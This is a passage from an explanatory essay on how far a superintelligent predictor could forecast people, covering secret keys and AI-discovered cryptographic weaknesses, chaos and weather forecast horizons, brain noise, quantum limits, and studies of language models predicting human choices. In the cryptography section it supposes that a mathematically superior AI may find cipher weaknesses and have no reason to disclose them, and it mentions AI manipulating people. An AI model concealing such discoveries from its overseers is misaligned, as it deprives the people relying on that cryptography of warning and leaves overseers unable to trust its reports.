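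If a person uses a 128-bit key for 1,000 rounds, then by Lemma 3.1 an unlimited predictor can be right at least 93.6 per cent of the time. A powerful but limited predictor that can't finish searching for the key does no better than chance.

A memorable key can be strong. Ten words picked by rolling dice, from a list of 7,776, contain about 129 bits of randomness. Even a key made up in someone's head could be strong if it were long enough. Suppose a person types 300 bits, trying to make them random, and a computer uses a hash function to condense them into a 128-bit key. If the predictor can guess each typed bit with 64 per cent accuracy, it would have to try more than 10⁸⁰ sequences for an even chance of finding the right one. Trying every 128-bit key would be quicker. But if it could guess each bit with 95 per cent accuracy, it would need only about 10²⁵ tries, or about three hours at 10²¹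 tries a second.

### Stolen keys and broken ciphers

If a person has memorized the key, any description of their brain good enough to simulate their thoughts probably contains it, so a predictor with that description could read the key instead of guessing it. A secret key is therefore useful only against a predictor limited to observing the person from outside.

Keeping the key on a phone may be no safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software researchers pointed it at. That software included several widely used encryption libraries, where the flaws came from programmers' mistakes rather than from the mathematics.

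A stolen key also does more damage than an observed coin toss, because it reveals every choice the person makes with it, including future ones, rather than just one. Someone who can secretly toss a new coin for each choice is better off without a key.

The mathematics can fail too. Anthropic's report describes an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was a candidate for a US standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness that Claude, working with one researcher, found in 60 hours for about $100,000. The designers had expected an attack on the smallest version to take 2⁶⁴ steps, but this one took 2³⁸. A computer doing a billion steps a second would need almost 600 years for 2⁶⁴ steps and less than five minutes for 2³⁸.

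Anyone can check this result by running the attack and seeing whether it recovers the key, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out. The attack's difficulty still grows exponentially with the length of the key, so users could restore HAWK's intended protection by doubling the key's length, although this would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

HAWK is for signing documents. To generate random-looking choices, a person would more likely use a cipher such as AES, the most common way of encrypting data with a shared secret key. Encrypting the numbers 1 to 8 with AES produces 1,024 pseudorandom bits, enough for 1,000 rounds of matching pennies. Claude also found an attack on a weakened form of AES that scrambles the data seven times instead of ten. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it needs the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ texts of the attacker's choosing.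 It doesn't break full AES, and a player would never encrypt texts for the predictor.

In late November 2026, people began to suspect that AI companies had found something more serious. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported the speculation, and *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) gave a reason to doubt it the same day. A week later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced jointly that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

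Those standards mainly replace public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. Since the two companies recommend switching to them, the weaknesses are probably in the older public-key methods. Pimpale had already warned in September that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions (*AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, 2026). A person who wants to be unpredictable never has to share the key with anyone, so they don't need public-key methods.

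The statement is still bad news for anyone who relies on a key against a superintelligent predictor. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that the weaknesses have always existed. Human experts had missed them, and a predictor that is better at mathematics than everyone else may have found others that nobody has published, and would have no reason to disclose them.

### Whether one-way functions exist

No proof rules out a fast attack on every cipher. benwr (2026), in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, explains that cryptography relies on problems that seem easy to pose and hard to solve, and that practically none of them has been proved hard. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy. Nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product, but such a method might exist.

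A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle P versus NP, the most famous problem in computer science. The problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The proof would show that the answer is no, since one-way functions could not exist otherwise. Checking a proposed input only requires running the function forwards, so finding the input would be easy too.

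AI has not solved this problem, though it has solved many other famous ones this year. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes a public project in which many AI agents have worked on it since 22 November, and finds no sign that they are close. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers have regarded this conjecture as a "warmup" for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

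Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that a secret key is safe. It would show only that some problems are hard in the worst case, whereas a one-way function has to be hard to invert for almost every randomly chosen input. The theorem of Budinich and Fortnow applies only when *n* is sufficiently large, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular 128-bit key is safe.

If one-way functions do not exist, there are theoretically fast methods for finding patterns in any stretched key, though they might be too slow to use in practice. People could still toss a coin for every choice, because a fair coin's randomness doesn't depend on unproved mathematics.

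### What a coin cannot hide

A coin or a key hides which option a person will take, but not which options they are choosing between. The predictor may know those options very well, since they depend on what the person wants, can reach and is willing to do. It can also know the odds of each. If a man decides to roll a die and start a fire if it lands on six, no predictor can tell whether he will start one, but a one-in-six chance of arson is high enough to justify taking away his matches.

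The coin also hides the choice only until it lands. Suppose a man tosses a coin to decide which of two stations to attack, each half an hour away. An AI that sees the result, or sees which way he turns at the first junction, has most of that half hour to respond. To keep his choice secret, he would have to toss the coin out of sight and make his preparations look the same for both stations. A secret key avoids a visible toss, but the AI could still see which station he walks towards.

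Now suppose that the AI has to commit itself beforehand. If an attacker chooses uniformly among *n* targets and the AI can protect *k* of them:

chance of stopping the attack = *k*/*n*

If a robber picks his target by flipping coins, the AI's chance of stopping him doesn't depend on which *k* targets it protects or how much computing power it has. With guards for three of twelve shops, it stops him a quarter of the time. With guards for all twelve, it always stops him, so flipping coins doesn't help.

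A single safeguard can sometimes cover every option. A poisoner might use a perfectly unpredictable quantum process to choose among fifty restaurants, but he will need poison whichever one it selects. If the only pharmacist who stocks it refuses to sell it to him, all fifty restaurants are safe.

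## Noise, chaos and what cannot be measured

A person who has neither a coin nor a key may still be hard to predict. Neurons are noisy, accidents happen, and no instrument measures the world perfectly. Small measurement errors often stay small and do little harm to a forecast, but in a chaotic system they grow exponentially until the forecast is useless.

### The forecast horizon

Let *d*₀ be the error in the predictor's measurement of the starting state, and let *L* be the rate at which errors grow. After a time *t*, the error is

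*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ exp(*Lt*)

Let *D* be the largest error the predictor can tolerate. Setting *d*(*t*) equal to *D* and taking logarithms gives the time at which the forecast stops being useful, which is the forecast horizon:

*t* = (1/*L*) ln(*D*/*d*₀)

Ganguly gives essentially the same formula. Suppose errors double every second, which makes *L* about 0.69 per second, and the predictor can tolerate an error of one metre.

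| Error in the first measurement | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 10 seconds |
| 1 micrometre | 20 seconds |
| 1 nanometre | 30 seconds |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement precision extends the forecast by ln(1,000)/*L*, or about 6.9/*L*, which is ten seconds here. The gain is the same however precise the instruments already were.

Computing power doesn't appear in the formula. More of it helps a predictor whose model is crude or slow, but once the model is exact and runs faster than the events, a machine a million times more powerful has the same prediction horizon. It could calculate with more decimal places, but nobody has measured the extra digits.

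The formula applies only while errors are small. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) describes a later stage in turbulent fluids, when errors grow as a power of time instead of exponentially.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers an idealized game in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks of radius *R*, arranged in a triangle with gaps of width *G*. If two possible paths of the ball are a tiny distance *x* apart when they reach a disk, they strike its curved surface at points that face in slightly different directions. These directions differ by an angle of at least *x*/*R*, and the bounce doubles this difference. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the paths are at least 2*Gx*/*R* apart.

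With *R* = 2 cm and *G* = 5 cm, every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. If the error starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres = 2.4 cm

This gap is more than the radius of a disk, so one path could hit the middle of a disk that the other misses. Heninger concludes that no intelligence can predict the ball more than 12 bounces ahead, even though the rules are simple enough to apply with a ruler and compass.

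A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would let a predictor forecast about three bounces ahead. Making the camera a million times more accurate, enough to locate the ball to within an atom's width, would add only about nine more bounces.

Heninger says that quantum physics rules out measuring the ball's position more finely than an atom's width. The quantum limit for an 80-gram steel ball is roughly ten million times finer, but the correction hardly matters because it would make only another ten bounces predictable.

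AI Impacts argues that some uncertainty about any system always remains, because instruments have limited precision, outside forces disturb it and heat keeps its atoms moving. Once chaos has amplified this uncertainty enough, extra intelligence can't recover the lost information. A superintelligence might still predict statistics, such as how often the ball hits each disk, but some chaotic systems also switch unpredictably between different kinds of behaviour, which makes even the statistics unreliable. AI Impacts suggests that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, because a manipulator benefits from knowing how they will respond to what it says.

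*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if chaos prevented a superintelligence from planning much better than people do, the same reasoning would wrongly show that people can't plan well either. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks chaos makes a superintelligence harmless, but AI Impacts makes the narrower claim that some particular skills have a low ceiling.

### Why weather forecasts fail after about two weeks

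Scientists have studied the limits of prediction most thoroughly in weather forecasting. According to *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026), *L* is about 0.2 to 0.4 per day for models of the atmosphere, so errors double every two or three days. With *L* at 0.3, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by 23 days.

Finer measurement probably can't extend weather forecasts indefinitely, because errors at the smallest scales grow fastest. An error about a single cloud doubles much sooner than an error about a storm system a thousand kilometres wide. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simple model of turbulence to show that each finer level of measurement can therefore extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement adds five days and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total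 never exceeds ten days.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, used two detailed weather models to test how far ahead such weather can be predicted. At the time, useful forecasts reached about ten days ahead, up from seven days three decades earlier. The researchers ran a leading European model ten times from starting states that differed by a tenth of the usual measurement error. By day 15, the runs differed nearly as much as weather picked at random for the time of year. Northern Europe had a cold surge in the period they studied, but one run forecast mild weather there and extreme cold across most of the United States. The researchers concluded that reducing the starting error tenfold extends useful forecasts by at most five days, and that the limit is about two weeks.

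Machine-learning weather models have reopened the question. They learn from decades of weather records and often outperform models that solve the equations of physics. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), gave six machine-learning models starting states that differed by a thousandth of normal measurement error. In a physics-based model, such tiny errors grow quickly in storms and eventually affect weather across the planet. None of the six reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast early growth. In others, the fast growth was numerical noise, which in some cases disappeared when the model ran on a different type of processor.

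In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in four models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread from small to large scales, as they should, but the models reproduced the fast initial growth poorly.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast events. That is a better explanation than that the atmosphere is more predictable than Lorenz thought. They compared versions of the Pangu-Weather model with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. With one-hour steps, small errors grew much faster and the forecasts were useful for only two days. The researchers argue that a model trained on coarse data learns the average effect of clouds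 on large weather systems without tracking the clouds, so it avoids the errors that come with tracking them.

A test confirmed this using a set of equations in which 8 slow quantities interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained only on widely spaced readings of the slow quantities forecast them about seven times more accurately than one trained on all the data. Its errors also grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the real system. This suggests that leaving out detail could improve a forecast of people's behavior if the predictor needs only the large-scale result.

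Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they used the weather that followed to adjust the starting state for the weather model GraphCast. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, yet they reduced the forecast error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In a smaller set of more precise calculations, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33 days.

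But a forecaster can make these adjustments only after seeing the weather. Someone with a month of later data can search for a starting state that leads to the right result in the model, but this doesn't show that anyone could have measured that state beforehand. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's faults. The adjusted starting states reduced GraphCast's error at four days by 62 per cent, but when Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by only 21 per cent. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may have little effect on large weather systems. Experiments with GraphCast can't settle this, because the model lacks the fast growth of small errors that is supposed to limit forecasts.

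### Noise in the brain

Neurons signal one another through junctions called synapses, which often fail to pass a signal on. The channels that let charged atoms into a neuron also open and close partly at random. This noise comes from the motion of molecules, which no scanner can track throughout a living brain.

Chaos could amplify the noise. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews evidence of chaotic activity in the neurons of sea slugs, lobsters and other animals. Errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds in one group of guinea pig neurons, and every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in human brains during epileptic seizures. An error grows about a millionfold in 20 doublings, which would take 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the guinea pig rate and 6 to 10 seconds at the seizure rate.

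We can't use these figures to work out how far ahead a decision can be predicted, because two brains can differ in the timing of millions of signals and still produce the same decision. The brain also averages out some of its noise. If 10,000 neurons carry the same message and their errors are independent, the error in their average is only a hundredth of the error in one neuron, but averaging doesn't remove errors that many neurons share. The nervous system also seems to filter out some very weak signals. A light-sensitive cell in the eye can respond to a single particle of light, but the retina seems to send no signal to the brain until it has detected about ten.

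Brains can also switch between chaotic and orderly activity. Neurons in a rabbit's smell centre normally fire chaotically, but settle into a regular rhythm when the rabbit recognizes a smell. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary human brain activity is chaotic, because recordings from the scalp can look much the same whether they contain chaos or noise.

The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather* describes a hypothesis that healthy brains stay close to the boundary between order and disorder, where they work best. If so, *L* might be near zero and small disturbances would grow slowly. AI Impacts still thinks it likely that in some circumstances chaos amplifies molecular noise enough to affect behaviour. Nobody has demonstrated this whole process or measured how often noise changes a decision.

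### Close decisions and easy ones

How much noise matters depends on how close the decision is. Suppose a woman values one option more than another by an amount *g*. Noise adds a random amount to the comparison, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. She picks the option she likes less only if the noise favors it by more than *g*.

| Strength of preference (*g*/*s*) | Chance that noise reverses the choice |
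|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |

The top row might represent a choice between two similar sandwiches, and the bottom row her decision to attend her own wedding. A predictor that knows her preferences exactly, but not the noise, is right 54 per cent of the time about the sandwich and almost always right about the wedding. If a tenth of her decisions were like the sandwich and the rest like the wedding, the predictor would be right about 95 per cent of the time.

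Matching pennies is designed so that players have no reason to prefer heads or tails, so noise could matter a great deal. It matters much less when someone is determined to hurt a particular person, because that determination makes the attempt predictable. The details of the attempt may still be close decisions, such as which of two similar knives to take or whether to leave at eight or at ten past.

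### How chance changes the choices people face

Chance also affects what a person encounters. Suppose it rains at five o'clock, so a man takes the bus instead of walking. He sits next to an old colleague, who offers him a job in another city. The predictor may have predicted years earlier that he would accept such an offer, but not that he would receive one.

Many of these events depend on things that are themselves chaotic. Nobody can forecast more than about two weeks ahead whether it will rain at five o'clock. AI Impacts also cites evidence that traffic flow can vary chaotically, which affects who arrives on time and who meets whom.

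Small chances add up. Suppose that on any given day there is a 5 per cent chance that some unforeseeable event puts a person on a noticeably different course. The chance that a detailed forecast is still on track is then

after two weeks: 0.95¹⁴ = 49 per cent

after a month: 0.95³⁰ = 21 per cent

People usually return to their habits and strong preferences after a disruption, so forecasts of these stay accurate for longer. The man will probably pay his rent whether or not he took the bus.

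More computing power helps here, up to a point. A predictor that can't tell whether it will rain can work out what the man would do in either case. But each additional yes-or-no event doubles the number of cases, so 20 events give 2²⁰, or about a million. The predictor from the earlier examples runs a million times faster than a brain, so it would need about a day to simulate one day of the man's thoughts in every case. With 21 events it would need two days, and the man would act before it finished. It could simulate a random sample of the cases instead, but that would give it only the odds of what he will do.

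### Whether even the odds are knowable

A predictor that can't measure every molecule might still be able to estimate how often noise will tip a decision each way. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson explores the possibility that it can't predict even these frequencies.

In quantum physics, anyone who knows a system's quantum state can calculate the exact odds of each measurement result. For example, a particle of light always passes through a polarizing filter if its polarization, or direction of vibration, lines up with the filter. If the two differ by 30 degrees, it has a 75 per cent chance of passing through, and at 60 degrees the chance is 25 per cent. But someone who receives a single particle of unknown polarization can't find out the angle, because a test shows only whether the particle got through, and the test destroys or alters the original state.

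Making copies and testing each of them would solve this problem, but the no-cloning theorem says that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine could turn a particle in state 0 into the pair 00, and a particle in state 1 into the pair 11. Quantum states can also combine, and any quantum process must act on each part of a combination separately. Leaving out the scaling factors, the machine would therefore do this:

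0 + 1 → 00 + 11

But two copies of the combined state would be

(0 + 1)(0 + 1) = 00 + 01 + 10 + 11

The results are different, so the machine fails to copy the combination.

Aaronson suggests that some quantum states may have survived undisturbed since the early universe. No known law determines what those states were or how likely each one was. If a brain amplified such states into choices, a predictor couldn't calculate the odds of those choices without measuring the states, and measuring would disturb them. The physicist Niels Bohr suggested something similar in 1932, saying that tracing the role of single atoms in an animal would probably kill it.

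Aaronson is sceptical of the idea himself, and claims only that it makes sense and that evidence could prove it wrong. There are several reasons to doubt it:

- The predictor may not need the quantum states. If choices depend on the connections between neurons, their voltages and the chemicals around them, ordinary measurements could in principle be enough. AI Impacts describes quantum effects that plants use in photosynthesis and some birds in navigation, but knew of no evidence for anything similar in human brains.
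- Weather presumably amplifies unknown quantum states too, yet forecasters give reliable odds of rain. Aaronson accepts this about weather, so the proposal needs brains to be different in some way.
- Many statisticians think a rational person can put a probability on anything. For a particle of unknown polarization, they would say 50 per cent. Aaronson replies that rational people can start from different probabilities, and that nothing determines who is right.

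The proposal also makes little difference when a person has a strong preference. Suppose unknown quantum states could change the chance that the woman skips her wedding, but never raise it above one in a million. The predictor could still be almost certain that she would attend without knowing the exact odds.

An experiment could refute the proposal. Researchers would have to scan a living brain in great detail without harming it, forecast the odds of thousands of the person's choices, and compare the forecasts with what the person did. Aaronson says the proposal would be false if brains turned out to be as predictable as an ordinary computer with a random number generator attached. No existing scanner is close to good enough for this test, and failed forecasts might only mean that the scan was too crude. A more practical step would be to find out whether single molecular events inside neurons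 ever change a choice. If the effects of these events always average out, unknown quantum states can't affect what people do.

### Short forecasts and small corrections

Chaos spoils only forecasts that reach beyond the predictor's horizon. Dorst uses this point in the argument about the box with two lights. If the horizon is ten seconds and the box flashes after one, measurement errors can't explain why the prediction fails.

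The same point helps a predictor that keeps its predictions secret. An AI that can't tell on Monday what a man will do on Saturday can measure him again on Saturday and forecast only the next few seconds. This is useful only if the AI can act in that time. It could cut the wire to a detonator in a few seconds, but it couldn't evacuate a stadium.

People also control many unstable things without forecasting them far ahead. Someone balancing a broom upright on one hand has to keep correcting it, because a slight tilt grows exponentially. Frequent corrections can also control a chaotic system. In the example of errors that double every second, suppose a controller measures the error every second and pushes the system back to within a millimetre of its intended path. The error then never exceeds two millimetres, and the controller never has to forecast more than one second ahead. If it waited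 ten seconds, the error would be about a metre and the correction would have to be roughly a thousand times as large.

Avoiding the chaos is often easier still. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that returns it to them, so it spends little time among the disks. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You can't predict a game of pinball* remarks that control usually works this way. Similarly, an AI can prevent a fight between two men in a crowded bar by arranging for them to drink in different bars, without having to predict every insult and shove.

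Steering a brain is harder. According to AI Impacts, a controller must counteract the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and do so before the error grows too large. If the disturbances come from molecules inside the brain, the corrections would have to reach those molecules, which is why AI Impacts thinks complete control of a brain is impossible. If they come mostly from the person's surroundings, someone who controls those surroundings has a much better chance of steering the brain.

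A protective AI needs far less than complete control over a man to keep him away from explosives. It can let his thoughts wander unpredictably and step in only when he walks towards the explosives. But unlike objects, people respond to being steered. If he notices that a friend phones every time he turns down a certain street, he may stop answering. A lock on the explosives store would still work, because it doesn't depend on how he reacts.

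## How well people are predicted in practice

Existing predictors of people work from records of behaviour, such as earlier choices, questionnaire answers or phone locations. Nobody has built one that simulates a particular person's brain. Their accuracy means little without a baseline to compare it with. A forecaster who predicts every morning that a certain shop will open may be right 99 per cent of the time, but anyone who knows that shops usually open could do as well.

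### Choices in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. They built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices. In some of these experiments, people chose repeatedly between two options and learned from the results which one paid better. Centaur reads the instructions and everything the person has done so far, then gives a probability for each possible next choice.

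The researchers kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and tested Centaur on them. Each prediction gets a penalty:

penalty = −ln(probability given to the choice the person made)

A model that gave the actual choice a probability of 100 per cent would have a penalty of 0. The right-hand column shows the average penalty converted back into a probability.

| Model | Average penalty | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
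|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Older models, each built for one kind of experiment | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur beat the older models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because each older model used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from the transcript. Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments unlike those it was trained on, including one on logical reasoning.

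Critics doubt that Centaur understands the experiments. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for the four tasks on which it did best with an order to always answer "J". Centaur mostly did not follow the order, and still predicted people better than the older models on all four tasks. It also beat the older models on all four when Liu and Ding removed the instructions altogether, though it predicted less well than with the real ones. They conclude that it relies on statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate answers.

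A predictor can reasonably use such cues, since a habit is evidence about what someone will do next. But a person who wants to escape prediction can change the habit, as players did against Shannon's machine.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicts a person's next choice well when it can see their actual choices up to that point, but behaves much less like a person when it has to continue from its own earlier outputs. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur explored like a person in one of these tasks, so the two groups disagree. Forecasting a whole afternoon rather than the next minute requires a model to continue from its own outputs. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, in which the sorting rule changes without warning, a specialized model predicted people better than Centaur, which kept following the old rule for longer than people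 do.

A larger collection of experiments, with 208,021 participants, shows that a more capable model can be worse at predicting people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared "base" models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions that companies had trained further to be helpful assistants or to reason correctly. The further-trained versions were nearly always worse at predicting people. The gap was small, around a tenth of a standard deviation, but it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of the Qwen models. Base models meanwhile kept improving. A likely reason for the gap, at least for reasoning tasks, is that people make mistakes and the extra training teaches a model not to.

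### Forecasting the results of experiments

Language models are better at predicting what groups of people will do on average. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In such an experiment, some people might read a message about a policy while others don't, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' answers. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer the surveys in the role of many different Americans, then calculated the effects from its answers. The correlation between these predicted effects and the real ones was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters.

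The final version of *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the actual effects stayed high for experiments that were unpublished when its training data ended, so the model wasn't just repeating results from that data. But it systematically overestimated the size of the effects. The correlations were also lower for 606 effects from "megastudies", which test many interventions at once, though pooled expert forecasts of those effects were no better than GPT-4's.

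The newest test, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), uses much stronger models. Vivalt gave them the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked how large each effect would be. The table covers 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026, after the models' training data ended. Effects are in standard deviations.

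| Forecaster | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predicts no effect | 0.0400 |
| Always predicts the average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

GPT-6 Astra's error is 39 per cent lower than that of a forecaster who always predicts the average. The models' uncertainty estimates were also roughly accurate, since about 80 per cent of the results fell inside the ranges they gave an 80 per cent chance.

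Averages are easier to predict than individuals, because individual quirks cancel out in a large group. Suppose a reminder raises people's savings by a tenth of a standard deviation. A forecaster who knew this exactly could tell a government whether to send the reminder. But if savings follow a bell curve, only 54 per cent of recipients would save more than the average person who didn't get it, so the forecaster would still know almost nothing about how much any one recipient would save.

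### Forecasting one particular person

To predict individuals, researchers build "digital twins", language models that receive a lot of information about one person and answer questions as that person would. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), one widely used data set covers 2,058 Americans who each answered 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and shopping choices. They answered some of the questions again two weeks later, which shows how consistent their answers are.

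*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that its basic twins were 71.7 per cent accurate on average, which is about 87.7 per cent of the people's own consistency. These figures imply that the people were about 82 per cent consistent. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers checked.

Much of a twin's accuracy may come from knowing what people in general are like. If most people rate themselves 3 or 4 out of 5 for friendliness, a model that always answers 3.5 is usually close, but it can't tell a friendly person from an unfriendly one. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested for this with personality questionnaires. Even after reading a person's writing, many models gave answers close to the population average or to their own general expectations. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

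The 2026 study of base models and assistants supports the same conclusion. Giving a model a participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers changed its predictions of that person's choices by at most 0.02 standard deviations, sometimes for the worse. A short personal description therefore seems to add little. A record of what the person has just done in the same task, which Centaur had, may be far more useful.

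Training on people's behaviour helps more. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million individual answers from 210 experiments. On studies the model had never seen, its predictions matched the spread of people's answers 26 per cent better than before the training, and 13 per cent better than those of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. This result is again about predicting groups rather than individuals.

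### Which errors could a better predictor remove?

A prediction can fail because of a poor model, missing information, or chance. Researchers can detect a poor model by training a better one on the same data, but missing information and chance are harder to tell apart.

Suppose a man takes the bus to work on 70 days out of 100 and walks on the other 30. A predictor that knows only this can do no better than predict "bus" every day, and is right 70 per cent of the time. Now suppose it also learns that he took the bus on all 60 rainy days but on only ten of the 40 dry ones. By predicting "bus" in the rain and "walk" otherwise, it is right on 90 days. Knowing the weather cuts its errors from 30 to ten, so most of the error that looked like chance came from missing information. The remaining ten errors might come from noise in his brain, or from a heavy bag that nobody recorded.

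The "noise ceiling" is the best score that any model could reach with given information. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* estimates one from how often people name different emotions for the same face. If viewers disagree about a face, no model that knows only how its muscles move can match all of them. But a model that also had other information, such as who is looking, might predict some of the disagreement.

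Vivalt corrected for one source of chance, sampling error. A published effect is only an estimate from a sample, so even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss the published one slightly. On average, the square of that miss equals the square of the standard error, and most papers report the standard error. A standard error of 0.08, for instance, adds 0.0064 to the average squared error. After subtracting this noise for the 538 effects that had the necessary figures, Vivalt estimated GPT-6 Astra's average squared error at 0.0145, compared with 0.0383 for always predicting no effect.

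The consistency of the people with digital twins looks like a ceiling too, but it isn't one. Suppose that someone answers each yes-or-no question with their usual answer 90 per cent of the time, and with the other answer 10 per cent of the time, at random. The chance that they give the same answer twice is

0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent

but a predictor that knows their usual answers is right 90 per cent of the time. A twin could therefore predict people better than their own earlier answers do, even if all their inconsistency were pure chance. If some of it came from mood or recent events, a predictor that knew about these could do better still.

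### The 93 per cent ceiling on predicting where people go

In 2010, Song and colleagues estimated that no method could predict people's locations more than 93 per cent of the time. *The impact of human mobility data scales and processing on movement predictability* describes their method. They used the phone records of 45,000 people to find which mobile phone tower each person was using in each hour. They then used a compression program to measure how much each person's movements repeated, which gives the entropy *S*, the average uncertainty in bits about the next location given all the earlier ones.

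*An entropy-based approach to the study of human mobility and behavior* gives the equation that turns this into a ceiling. If *N* is the number of different places and *Π* is the highest possible accuracy, then

*S* = −*Π* log₂ *Π* − (1 − *Π*) log₂(1 − *Π*) + (1 − *Π*) log₂(*N* − 1)

The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether the best guess will be right. The last is the uncertainty about where the person is if that guess is wrong. For someone with 75 possible places, *Π* is 93 per cent at an entropy of 0.8 bits and 84 per cent at 1.6 bits.

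Much of this predictability comes from people staying where they are. Someone who changes location twice a day is in the same place as an hour earlier 22 hours out of 24, so a program that always predicts no change is right 92 per cent of the time, but it is wrong every time the person moves, which is when a protector would most want to know. *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* (Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues, 2019) lists later estimates of the ceiling. The ceiling for predicting the next different place was only about 71 per cent, and one estimate was as low as 65 per cent. The ceiling also depends on how finely researchers divide time and space. *Multiscale entropy rate analysis of complex mobile agents* adds that Song's data covered mainly city dwellers who used their phones regularly.

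The supposed ceiling was also too low for some data. Kulkarni and colleagues calculated it for people in Lyon, around Lake Geneva and in Beijing, then trained several kinds of neural network to predict where the same people would go next. The best networks beat the ceiling on all three data sets. The researchers explain that the usual calculation misses links between visits that are far apart in a person's record, so it overestimates the uncertainty. The calculation also uses only past locations, so a predictor that could read someone's calendar would face a different ceiling.

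### Predicting how lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in 2020, tested predictions over years instead of hours. It used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child. The organizers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 items of information about each family, from the child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction.

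The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect. Complex machine-learning methods did only slightly better than a simple formula that used four pieces of information chosen by an expert.

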